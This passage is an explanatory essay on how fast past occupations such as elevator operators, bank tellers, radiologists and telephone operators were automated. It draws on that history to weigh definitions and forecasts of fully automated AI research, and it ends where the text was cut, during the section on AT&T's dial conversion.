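# What the historical speed of whole-role automation implies for automated AI research

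## What counts as automating a whole role?

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. Usually a machine takes over part of a job, the worker does more of the rest, and the job continues under the same name for decades. But automation has ended a few jobs almost completely. AI companies now use AI models to write and test the software behind their next models. This most directly affects research engineers, the technical staff who build and run the experiments, code and training systems that produce new models.

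How soon machines could replace research engineers altogether matters beyond the companies that employ them. Many forecasters think fully automated AI research would greatly speed up AI progress, because AI would then be improving AI without waiting for human labor. Some of them expect full automation within about a year, and others expect it much later. The record of earlier occupations bears on that disagreement, but people use "automated" to mean several different things, so two people can agree on every date in a case history and still disagree about how fast the change was.

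### Tasks, roles and job titles

The labor economist David Autor defined a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". His examples, quoted in Epoch AI's review of the automation literature, include moving an object and performing a calculation. A role is the bundle of tasks that an employer hires one kind of worker to do.

A secretary types letters, keeps a diary, answers the telephone, books travel and receives visitors. Epoch AI's review distinguishes full automation, partial automation and deskilling, and machines can affect the typing in each of these ways. Dictation software can produce the whole letter, a spelling checker only makes the typist faster, and a stock template lets a beginner write a passable letter. Each changes how the secretary spends the day without ending the role. Whole-role automation occurs when the employer no longer needs people for any of the secretary's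 tasks.

A job title can disappear before the whole role has been automated. If software takes over all of a secretary's work except keeping the diary and receiving visitors, managers may do those two tasks themselves. The firm then has no secretaries, but people still do part of the job. Employment statistics alone cannot distinguish this from full automation.

Estimates of automation risk also depend heavily on whether researchers assess tasks or whole occupations. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which occupations machines could fully automate, extrapolated from the answers, and put about half of US employment at high risk. Three years later, Arntz and colleagues assessed the tasks within jobs and, according to Epoch AI, put the share at 9 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The two studies cover different countries, but that hardly explains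 a fivefold gap.

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task, and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. The 69-year gap is strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task ought to be able to fill every occupation. Respondents presumably pictured something different when the question mentioned occupations.

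### Four dates and the intervals between them

For any role that machines have ended, four dates are worth looking up:

- First working machine: the year when a machine first does the role's central work under ordinary conditions.
- First serious adoption: the year when employers go beyond trials and put the machine into widespread service.
- Start of the role's decline: the year after which the number of people in the role falls and does not recover.
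- Near disappearance: the year when only a remnant of the workforce remains. A handful of people often stay on for special customers or remote sites, so a threshold such as a 90 percent fall from the peak is more useful than the departure of the last worker.

Suppose, for illustration, that these dates are 1900, 1930, 1940 and 1955. The adoption lag, from a machine that can do the work to its widespread use, is then 30 years. The displacement time, from the start of the role's decline to its near disappearance, is 15 years. Someone who counts the 55 years from the invention to the near disappearance can correctly call the change slow, and a worker who joined in 1940 and lost the job before turning forty can correctly call it fast.

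The dates need not be evenly spaced, or even fall in this order. Employment can keep rising long after serious adoption if the machine makes the product cheaper and customers buy far more of it. It can also start falling before adoption, for reasons unrelated to machines. Dates for a whole country don't describe any single workplace. One site may switch from people to machines overnight, at a moment known as the cutover, while the national displacement time spans decades because sites switch in different years.

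Applying an adoption lag from a historical case to research engineers assumes that a machine able to do their whole job already exists. Applying a displacement time assumes that their numbers have already started to fall for good. If neither is true yet, the forecast also has to include the wait for the first working machine, and adoption histories contain little information about how long that will be. Forecasts of automation, by contrast, tend to leave out what happens after the machine exists. Most of the methods that Epoch AI reviewed assess whether AI could do a task in principle, and neglect costs, regulation and the reorganization of work around the machine. They concern the first of the four dates, but readers easily mistake them for forecasts of the last.

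### What research engineers do

Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) is the most detailed public description of the work. It lists more than sixty research and development tasks at a leading AI company, in six categories that follow the research cycle: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

The O*NET in the title is the US government's database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, and it is economists' standard source for studying automation. Its closest entry to AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task in that entry is studying problems and working out hardware or software solutions to them. That covers almost anything an engineer at an AI company might do. Epoch AI's researchers split a task further whenever they thought machines would plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

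The cycle starts with deciding what to try, such as which experiment to run next or whether a new recipe for post-training (the further training that follows a model's main training phase) deserves a larger and more expensive trial. The next steps are designing the experiment and writing and debugging its code. The Run category covers monitoring the runs, keeping large computer clusters working, and maintaining a stable service through which customers use the finished model.

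Monitoring a training run can involve active work. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of teaching notes, describes how the engineers who trained OPT-175B, a large language model, spent large parts of the day watching curves and system signals. When a run became unstable, they paused it or restarted it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from earlier in training. They also lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and replaced faulty machines.

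After an experiment, someone reads the results, decides whether an apparent gain is real, and tells colleagues. Much of the difficulty comes from doing all this at once. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning one small model, the kind of task that suits a benchmark, with coordinating five projects in a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success.

Epoch AI's researchers also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 2, the AI assists while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, people have little or no involvement. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports how Anthropic has since rated its own work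 on this scale. Even if every task were rated 4, a person would still have to supervise each one.

The researchers call their ratings quite subjective, and the list comes from reading and brainstorming rather than from observing engineers at work. The list covers a whole company, so no single engineer does all sixty tasks. Automation could also make some of the tasks pointless. AI systems that can exchange information in other ways may not need memos, and they might make progress by methods that look nothing like human research. A company could therefore stop needing people before machines had mastered every task on the list.

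### Competing definitions of full automation

We can test whether a role is automated without listing its tasks by asking what would happen if the people left. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) counts AI research and development as fully automated when dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent. She calls the threshold pretty arbitrary and warns that, for someone who expects such milestones within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

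She uses three milestones to put that threshold on a longer scale. Let *B* be the pace of progress with people and AI working together, *H* the pace with people alone, and *A* the pace with AI alone.

Adequacy is the point at which $A > 0$, meaning that the machines make at least some progress without any people. Farming has never reached it. If nobody could do farm work, the tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100 percent. Cotra guesses that taking away the machines instead would cut yields by well over 90 percent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because people and machines make each other productive, so a large contribution from machines is no evidence that they can do the work alone. AI research may also reach adequacy without anyone noticing, since no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

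AI reaches parity when $A > H$, meaning that losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. People may still be much better at many important subtasks at that point. AI reaches supremacy when $A > B$, meaning that removing the people would raise output. Cotra's example is chess, where a human partner now only adds cost for anyone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar.

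In the same notation, the dismissal test is $A > 0.75B$. Cotra places it somewhat beyond parity, which is reasonable but does not follow from the definitions. If AI alone achieved 80 percent of the joint pace and people alone achieved 90 percent, the company would pass the dismissal test but fail the parity test. Her ordering holds if people without AI would by then be very slow, as they probably would be in a laboratory that had rebuilt its work around AI.

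The AI Futures Project separates coding from research taste, the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from their results. Its first milestone, the Automated Coder, covers only coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), defines it as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The definition applies Cotra's parity to coding alone. The three forecasters' median dates for the milestone range from November 2027 to January 2030. The version in the AI Futures Project's model adds a limit: using no more than 5 percent of the company's computing power, the AI must code as productively as the human coders would without any AI.

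*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, set an older and much stricter milestone. Its "superhuman coder" had to complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. That definition also excluded deciding what to work on.

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone adds research taste to the requirements for an Automated Coder. Using 1 percent of the company's computing power, the system must match the research taste of a human staff in which everyone is as skilled as the company's top researcher. The project briefly describes this system as making all human researchers obsolete, but the formal test is weaker because it compares the system with excellent people who have no AI to help them. Such people might still add something to the AI's work.

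Other groups use other end points. METR is an organization that measures AI capabilities. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats coding and research taste as one quantity and sets the end point at 99 percent automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

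### Why engineers could remain after a milestone

If a company would slow by just under 25 percent without its technical staff, then those staff make it almost a third faster ($1/0.75 \approx 1.33$). In a close race with competitors, that speedup could easily be worth their salaries.

Human engineers would matter far more after the Automated Coder arrives than its name suggests. The threshold only requires the AI alone to match the engineers alone. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the speed of a worker or a team, and Kokotajlo's median estimate, in the update by Lifland and colleagues, is that coding uplift will be about 20 at that point. The project's full model gives 32. If both the definition and Kokotajlo's estimate hold, engineers and AI together would code about 20 times as fast as either could separately, and a company that fired its engineers then would lose around 95 percent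 of its coding speed. Research as a whole would slow by less, because it also depends on experiments and the computing power to run them.

Research engineers also do more than code. An Automated Coder does not have to be able to choose the next experiment or judge whether a surprising result deserves a larger run. If one of these tasks still needs a person and limits the output of everything else, it is a bottleneck task, and the employer has reason to keep people for it even if it used to take up little of the working day.

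"Would rather fire" and "could dismiss" describe hypothetical choices, so a company can meet either condition without dismissing anyone. Of the four dates, these milestones are closest to the first working machine. The adoption lag and the displacement time would still follow, though both may be short inside an AI company. Supremacy is the only milestone that removes the commercial reason for keeping people in the work at all. Even then, a company might keep some engineers because a regulator, or its own safety rules, required a human signature before a large training run. The role would be much reduced, but it would not have ended.

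## How often does automation end an occupation, and why do most survive?

Automation has very rarely eliminated an entire occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but he attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation. Some press accounts, such as Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*, give the total as 270.

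The other lost occupations ended for different reasons. Bessen cites boardinghouse keepers as an example of lost demand and telegraph operators as an example of obsolete technology. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* attributes 32 of the losses to lost demand and five to obsolescence. If those counts are right, 38 of the 271 occupations (14 percent) ended within sixty years, one of them because of automation.

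Census Bureau figures show that an occupation can end without automation. The number of people keeping boarding and lodging houses fell from about 165,000 in 1910 to 7,000 in 1970, although no machine could run a lodging house. Telegraph operators fell from about 75,000 in 1920 to 13,000 in 1970, as customers switched to other ways of sending messages. Elevator operators, the single clear case of automation, were also a small occupation, numbering 97,000 in 1950, or about one American worker in 600.

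### Testing the count

Bessen uses "automation" narrowly, for machines that take over the work or cut the labor it requires. The telephone ended the occupation of telegraph operator by making telegrams unnecessary, so no machine had to do everything an operator did. Adding the five obsolete occupations to the one that was automated gives six out of 271, or about 2 percent, that ended because of new technology of any kind.

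Bessen also leaves out self-service. An airline ticket kiosk passes the ticket agent's work to the traveler, and he points out that this may not reduce the total amount of labor. The line between self-service and automation is sometimes unclear, since a passenger who presses the button in an automatic elevator also does a little of the operator's old job.

The term "survival" is even less precise. When an occupation becomes very small, the census merges it with others, so Bessen had to judge what had happened to each renamed or merged occupation. An occupation can also lose nearly all its workers and remain on the list. In a 2022 study of jobs supposedly at risk from automation, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 50,820 telephone operators in 1999 and 5,160 in 2018, a fall of 90 percent. The occupation had already been shrinking for decades, and it still had its own line in the statistics.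 Over the same years the number of word processors and typists fell by 80 percent and the number of computer operators by 83 percent.

Work can also move between titles, so an occupation can shrink without its work disappearing. The bureau counted 528,600 computer programmers in 1999 and 230,470 in 2018, a loss of more than half. Software engineers meanwhile went from about 500,000 to nearly 1.4 million, though the later figure comes from a slightly broader count that includes the self-employed. The bureau's researchers attribute the decline in programmers mostly to offshoring, but some of it may just be relabeling.

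A bigger problem with treating one in 271 as the chance that automation ends a given occupation is that the count includes far more occupations that machines could not have taken over completely than ones they could. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes assessing 950 occupations with two colleagues for their suitability for machine learning. Machines could do some of the tasks in many of these occupations, but they could not do all of the tasks in any of them. If machines can almost never do all the tasks in an occupation, very few occupations will end through automation, even when employers want to automate them fully.

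So the count is good evidence that sixty years of technical progress seldom made machines able to do every task in a job. It includes only one clear case where they could, elevator operators, and that occupation did disappear. One case is very weak evidence about what employers do once a machine can do the whole job.

### Occupations that forecasters thought were at risk

Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast was based on 70 occupations that they assessed by hand. Bessen notes that they judged 37 of these fully automatable with the technology of the day, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. None of the 37 had been completely automated when he wrote three years later. Three years is a short test, but the number of loan officers fell by only 3.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

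In its own, broader test, the bureau examined 27 occupations that widely cited books and papers had described as vulnerable to robots and AI, including truck drivers, translators, fast food workers and paralegals. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than employment in general. Growth was 13.9 percent in the ten occupations with little exposure to earlier kinds of computing, but only 2.7 percent in the 17 that office software and the internet had already affected. Most of the large employment declines in the bureau's data came from the continuing effects of old technologies.

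Steep declines were also rare across the economy. Of the 669 occupations that the bureau could follow from 1999 to 2018, 21 shrank by half or more per decade, which leaves about a quarter of the jobs or less after 19 years. Those 21 occupations held 1 percent of all jobs in 1999. Another 80 lost between a quarter and a half of their jobs per decade.

These figures end before large language models came into use, so they test forecasts about the machine learning of the 2010s. They also support claims about groups of occupations better than claims about any single one. The bureau projected 7.8 percent growth for the 27 occupations together, which was very close to the actual figure. But its record on single occupations was poor. It projected a 3 percent fall for programmers, whose numbers fell by 41 percent, and an 11 percent fall for telemarketers, whose numbers fell by 51 percent.

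In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) sorted American jobs since 1880 into 20 broad groups. Their measure, churn, is the sum of the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, with decreases counted as positive. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, adding 1.7 and 1.4 points to churn.

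By this measure, 1940 to 1970 was the most disruptive period in the series and 1990 to 2017 the least, despite the anxiety about automation in the 2010s. *False Alarmism* (2017), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, had already found occupational churn at a historic low. The two studies use much of the same census data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

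Most large shifts in the past were slow. More than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm laborers in 1880, and the share fell by about 4 percentage points a decade until it reached roughly 3 percent in 1970. Deming and colleagues expect AI to take decades to change the labor market too, but they see signs that the pace has picked up. Retail sales jobs, for example, fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023 while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Deming and colleagues could not tell whether the faster changes after 2020 came from AI or the pandemic.

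Churn across 20 groups is a poor measure of how quickly a particular occupation can end. Typists, file clerks and telephone operators all belong to office and administrative support. If one of those occupations disappears while another in the group adds as many jobs as were lost, measured churn is zero.

### How cheaper output can preserve jobs

A machine that does part of a job lets each worker produce more, so the employer needs fewer workers for the same output. Employment falls only if output doesn't grow enough to make up the difference, which depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

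Suppose that output per worker rises by a factor *A*. If wages stay the same, labor is the only cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to $1/A$ of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage increase in sales that follows a 1 percent cut in price. If *e* is constant, sales rise by a factor of $A^e$. The number of workers is output divided by output per worker, so employment changes by a factor of $A^e / A = A^{e-1}$.

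If output per worker doubles and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, employment rises 41 percent (a factor of $2^{0.5}$). With an elasticity of 0.5, it falls 29 percent (a factor of $2^{-0.5}$). With an elasticity of 1, sales also double, so employment doesn't change.

Cotton and wool weaving is a large-scale example of the elastic case. Machines removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, according to Bessen, and the number of weaving jobs still rose. Each weaver produced 50 times as much, so people must have bought more than 50 times as much cloth. Some of that increase came from population growth and rising incomes, which the simple formula leaves out.

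But the elasticity of demand changes over time. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* uses two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries to show that automation first added jobs in each of them and later removed them. While cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, and a lower price let them buy many more. Once people had plenty of clothes, further price cuts sold little extra cloth, so rising productivity meant fewer weavers. Bessen's related chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, stresses that employment in all three industries grew strongly through many decades of very rapid productivity growth. Workers in those decades would have had good reason to think that machines created jobs, and no easy way to see when this would stop.

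The formula also overstates employment for workers whose pay is only a small part of the product's price. If labor makes up 20 percent of the cost of a product, doubling output per worker cuts the price by only 10 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 17 percent and employment falls by about 41 percent, whereas employment rose by 41 percent at the same elasticity when labor was the only cost.

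Computer use in one occupation can also affect employment in neighboring ones. Bessen's statistical work on the US since 1980 links an occupation's use of computers to employment growth about 1.7 percentage points a year faster. But an occupation grew more slowly when more of the other workers in its industry used them, and after accounting for this he found a net gain of only 0.45 percent a year. He gives the example of desktop publishing software, which let graphic designers compose finished pages themselves, so the number of designers grew and the number of typesetters fell. Firms may buy more computers for occupations that are already growing, in which case the association would overstate the effect of computers on employment.

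### Why the last tasks decide

The demand formula takes the rise in productivity as given, but we can calculate it from the share of the job that machines take over. If machines do, at no cost, work that took up a share *f* of working time, each unit of output needs $1-f$ of the labor it used to, and output per worker rises by a factor of $1/(1-f)$. Automating half of the job doubles output per worker, automating 90 percent multiplies it by 10, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100.

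Putting this factor into the demand formula in place of *A* gives the level of employment at each stage:

| Share of working time automated | Output per worker | Employment if *e* = 1.5 | Employment if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 2× | 141% | 71% |
| 90% | 10× | 316% | 32% |
| 99% | 100× | 1,000% | 10% |
| 100% | no worker needed | 0% | 0% |

With elastic demand, employment rises until 99 percent of the work is automated, then falls to zero at 100 percent. No real product would stay so elastic while its price fell a hundredfold, so a tenfold increase in jobs is unrealistic. But the zero in the last row holds at any elasticity, because once machines do everything, more demand creates no jobs in that role. Bessen makes the same point when he describes the difference between mostly and completely automated work as critical.

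The work left for people at 99 percent automation can be easy or low in status, as long as the output requires it and machines can't do it. Deming and colleagues recount that steam-powered machines raised productivity in threshing grain more than a hundredfold, but threshing was only one part of farming, and farmers still had to plow, sow and tend animals.

Supervision is also a remaining task. If checking the machines' work takes people a tenth of the time the work itself used to take, output per worker cannot rise more than tenfold, however fast the machines are.

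The calculation assumes that someone in the role keeps the last tasks. When these take only 1 percent of the old working time, an employer can easily give them to someone in another role, as with the secretary's diary and visitors, and the job title then disappears a little earlier than calculated.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over much of the cash handling that bank tellers used to do. The number of machines in the US rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Yet the number of tellers also rose, from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018), a blogger's review of the evidence. Bessen reports that full-time equivalent teller employment grew by 2 percent a year after 2000, faster than the labor force as a whole.

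His explanation combines both parts of the argument above. A branch still needed tellers for tasks that a cash machine could not do, but fewer of them. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened many more. Demand for branches was elastic enough to offset the loss of tellers in each one.

This case is weaker evidence that automation is harmless than people often claim, because the number of tellers seems to have grown much faster in the decades before. Census Bureau tables show about 135,000 tellers in 1960 and 254,000 in 1970. Comparing them with later figures from a different series suggests that the number nearly doubled in the 1960s, doubled again in the 1970s, and then grew by only about 10 percent in thirty years. Bessen attributes part of the earlier surge in bank employment to deregulation, so cash machines can't explain the whole slowdown. Still, there might have been considerably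 more tellers without the machines.

Mobile banking affected tellers differently because it can replace the whole visit to the bank, while a cash machine replaced only one part of it. Customers who pay bills and deposit checks on their phones gain little from another nearby branch, however cheaply the bank can run it. Demand for branches had protected tellers' jobs, but it did not last. US banks have closed more branches than they have opened since around 2010, and they now employ far fewer tellers than they did then.

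Much of this would not count as automation in Bessen's sense, because customers now do some of the work themselves and no longer want the rest. If bank tellers eventually disappear, someone repeating his count in 2070 might well put them in the same category as telegraph operators.

### Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was very pessimistic about their job prospects over the next five to ten years. A paper in a leading radiology publication, quoted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, also warned that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

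The bureau does not count radiologists separately, so its study uses figures from the American Medical Association. The number of radiologists working mainly in patient care rose from 28,444 in 2000 to 36,493 in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019, growing about 1.6 percent in the three years after Hinton's forecast. Radiologists' share of all physicians fell from 4.55 percent in 2010 to 4.26 percent in 2019, but that decline was gradual and began well before 2016. The full ten years of the forecast have now passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists.

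Hinton predicted that a whole role would be automated because software could do one of its tasks. Many papers had found that software matched or outperformed radiologists at interpreting particular kinds of image. The bureau accepts this in its study, but adds that radiology involves a wide variety of diagnostic and related tasks, and that it was an open question how soon AI could take over many of them. In the terms used above, Hinton treated *f* as if it were close to 1 when software could do only some of the work.

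Elastic demand doesn't explain the survival of radiologists as it does that of weavers. A radiologist's time is only part of the cost of a scan, and patients seldom choose scans by price, so faster reading would do little to increase the number of scans. The study lists an aging population, what insurers pay for imaging, and how many radiologists retire as other influences on the demand for radiologists. These can keep employment growing when productivity has barely changed. The figures up to 2019 are therefore better evidence of the gap between a good result in a research paper and a machine that does the job than of what happens to radiologists once such a machine exists.

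### The O-ring account and its limits

The demand formula explains how workers can keep their jobs when machines take over some tasks. Another argument, which goes back to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, explains why those workers may even become more valuable. Kremer named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an O-ring process, one bad step ruins the whole product. Alex Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works.

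In the simplest case, output is the product of the quality of every step. If there are ten steps, each with a quality of 0.9 out of 1, making the tenth perfect would add about 0.04 to output. If machines raised the other nine to 0.99 while the tenth stayed at 0.9, making the tenth perfect would add about 0.09, more than twice as much. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes David Autor's version of this point, that when computers make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human links in the chain become more valuable.

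Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added the worker's time, a fixed amount divided among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better, which they call the focus mechanism. Automating one task therefore changes how worthwhile it is to automate the next, so the tasks can't be judged one at a time. Partial automation can also raise workers' income. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure indices, which add up the automation risk of each task in a job, overstate how many people machines will displace when tasks depend on each other in this way.

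A toy example shows how a worker's focus makes the last task harder to automate. Suppose a job has three tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the three qualities multiplied together. A worker who divides the day evenly produces $1/27$, or about 0.037. If a machine of quality *m* takes over one task, the worker can spend half the day on each of the others, and output becomes $m/4$. This is an improvement if *m* is above about 0.15, even though the worker's own quality on that task was 0.33. Using the machine for a second task raises output only if *m* is above 0.25, and using it for the third only if *m* is above 1, because by then the worker is spending the whole day on that task.

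These thresholds are based only on output. The employer also pays a salary, which in this example ends only when the machine takes over the third task. Saving that salary could make a somewhat worse machine attractive for that task, even though the worker is hardest to outperform when focused on it alone. The O-ring account is a theory of partial automation, so its reasons for expecting a job to survive don't apply once the worker has no tasks left.

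People can lose a task even when they do it better than the machine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain. In this model, a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better if the step sits in the middle of such a chain, presumably because passing the work to a person and back costs more than the better quality is worth. The paper's data fit the model, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighboring ones. A bottleneck task at the end of the process, such as the final decision on whether to release a product, should therefore be safer from automation than an equally difficult one between two automated steps.

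Higher value per worker also doesn't mean more workers. If the remaining task takes little time and customers want only slightly more of the product, a firm can pay a few people very well and dismiss the others. Pay may not rise either if almost anybody could do the remaining task.

The mechanism that makes the last human task valuable also makes it a good target for automation. In the ten-step example, a better machine for the tenth step would have added 0.04 to output at first, but would add 0.09 after the other nine steps had improved. Technical obstacles may still prevent automation, and in AI research, choosing which experiments to run may be one of the tasks that is hard to automate. But the financial reward for overcoming such obstacles increases as machines get better at everything else.

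## Why did it take nearly ninety years to replace telephone operators?

In the early twentieth century, nearly every telephone call went through a human operator. Each customer's line ran to a local exchange, where an operator connected it to another line by plugging a cable into a switchboard. In March 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could make the connection instead. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978.

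By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce, so it had a lot to gain from replacing them. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company records and census data to explain why it still took so long. The two main reasons it gives are that much of the company's other work depended on operators and that machines saved little money in small towns.

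Dialing automated one task, connecting local calls, so telephone companies still employed operators for other services after the conversion of 1978. The census counted about 182,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1930, the most in any census from 1910 to 1940, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted more than a quarter as many in 1999. The two counts may not cover quite the same workers, but they suggest that the occupation did not come close to disappearing until some seventy years or more after its peak.

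### Thirty years before AT&T's first dial

In the system that grew out of Strowger's invention, each turn of the dial sent an electrical pulse down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the telephone the caller wanted. The first buyers were a few of the independent companies that had entered the business after AT&T's original patents expired in 1894. Some served rural areas where it was hard to provide operators around the clock. By 1904 AT&T's engineers could study Strowger exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and Grand Rapids.

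According to an internal history, AT&T's trials in the early 1900s showed that automatic equipment offered no significant savings and no better service than operators did. Operators were fast and accurate, and the company had spent decades improving the switchboards they used. AT&T tested automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907, but the machines took about another decade to match operators on connection times and error rates.

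Meanwhile the operators' work was getting harder. By about 1910, according to *Telephone Operators* on the engineering history site ETHW, calls in large cities came in so fast that operators could hardly look away from the switchboard. AT&T also worried about finding enough suitable young women at wages it was willing to pay. In 1917 its engineering department recommended automatic switching for large cities with several exchanges, which it expected to reduce the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent.

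The length of the adoption lag therefore depends on what counts as a working machine. The lag was 30 years if measured from Strowger's invention, but only a few years if measured from when machines could match operators in a large network. By the second measure, most of the early delay was spent waiting for better machines. But Feigenbaum and Gross show that better switches alone would not have been enough.

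### What depended on the operators

Large exchanges divided the work among several kinds of operator. An "A" operator answered the caller, took the request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. At peak times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000. Other operators set up long-distance calls, looked up numbers, or helped callers who had a wrong number or a bad line. "A" operators also monitored calls, timed them and wrote the tickets the company used to prepare its bills.

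Besides connecting calls, operators monitored them, assisted callers, and provided information and emergency services. A machine that only connected calls would have left nobody to do this other work, so the company had to find new ways to do it. It also had to rewire its exchanges, sometimes put up new buildings, hire people to maintain the machines, and give every customer a telephone with a dial.

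Even the telephone numbers were unsuitable for dialing. In a city with several exchanges, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but early dials had only digits, so callers couldn't dial the name. AT&T printed letters next to the digits so that callers could dial a three-character prefix for the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been feasible without this.

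Customers had to learn to dial, and AT&T taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations. Some resented doing the work themselves. The company's costs also shifted from wages that rose and fell with the number of calls to a large investment in equipment. Regulators had to approve any resulting change in prices.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the harder problem for AT&T was the interdependence between connecting calls and the work of other departments. They reject the explanation that AT&T could not separate connecting calls from operators' other tasks, because other workers took over those tasks once the machines arrived. After a city switched to dial, its telephone company employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers.

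### A model of one task that affects all the others

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how interdependence can make a cheaper machine unprofitable. A company carries out *n* activities, such as billing and publishing directories, and one shared task, connecting calls, is part of all of them. Either people or machines can do the shared task and each activity. The cost of activity *i* is

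$$g(i) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(\gamma_0 + \gamma_i) - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}(\gamma_0 = \gamma_i)$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if people do it, and $\gamma_i$ is defined the same way for activity *i*. Using machines for both saves *α*, half of it from each. The last term is the benefit *β*, which the company gets only when machines do both or people do both. Each task that the company automates also requires a fixed investment.

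The table compares the three relevant choices, with an example in which *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.3:

| Who does the work | Cost of each activity | In the example | Fixed investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $1-\beta$ | 0.7 | 0 |
| Machines do only the shared task | $1-\alpha/2$ | 0.9 | 1 |
| Machines do everything | $1-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.5 | $n+1$ |

Automating only the shared task raises the cost of every activity from 0.7 to 0.9, even though the machine is cheaper than people at that task. Whenever $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha/2$, automating only that task raises costs, and the company shouldn't install the machine even if it is free. Automating everything lowers the cost of each activity to 0.5, but a company with ten activities has to pay for eleven investments at once. That is worthwhile only if the company sells enough or the machines save enough relative to their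 price. So a company can reasonably automate nothing for decades and then automate everything at once after a moderate improvement in the machines or growth in its market.

This is a good explanation of how such a delay could happen, but it does not show how much of AT&T's delay it accounts for. The model assumes a benefit from matching methods, and Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate its size. AT&T also redesigned many other activities without automating them, so the model fits only if "machines do everything" includes adapting the rest of the company to the machine. The best evidence for the explanation is the long list of changes that AT&T had to make.

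AT&T also reduced the interdependence by developing semi-mechanical switchboards that let manual and automatic equipment work together. It could then convert a large city piece by piece, and a city could switch to dial while its neighbors kept their operators. Interdependence therefore better explains why AT&T started late than why it then needed another 59 years.

Some new technologies require fewer changes. Hybrid seed corn spread quickly where it suited local conditions, and Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers could plant it without changing much about how they farmed. But when the US tax service began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new taxpayer identification system and move work from local branches to central offices. The delay an employer should expect, whether it is a telephone company or an AI company, depends on how much of its other work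 assumes that people do the task.

### Why small towns came last

Once AT&T had started, it converted large cities first. The table shows how many adults lived in the average city in 1910, grouped by when the city first switched to dial:

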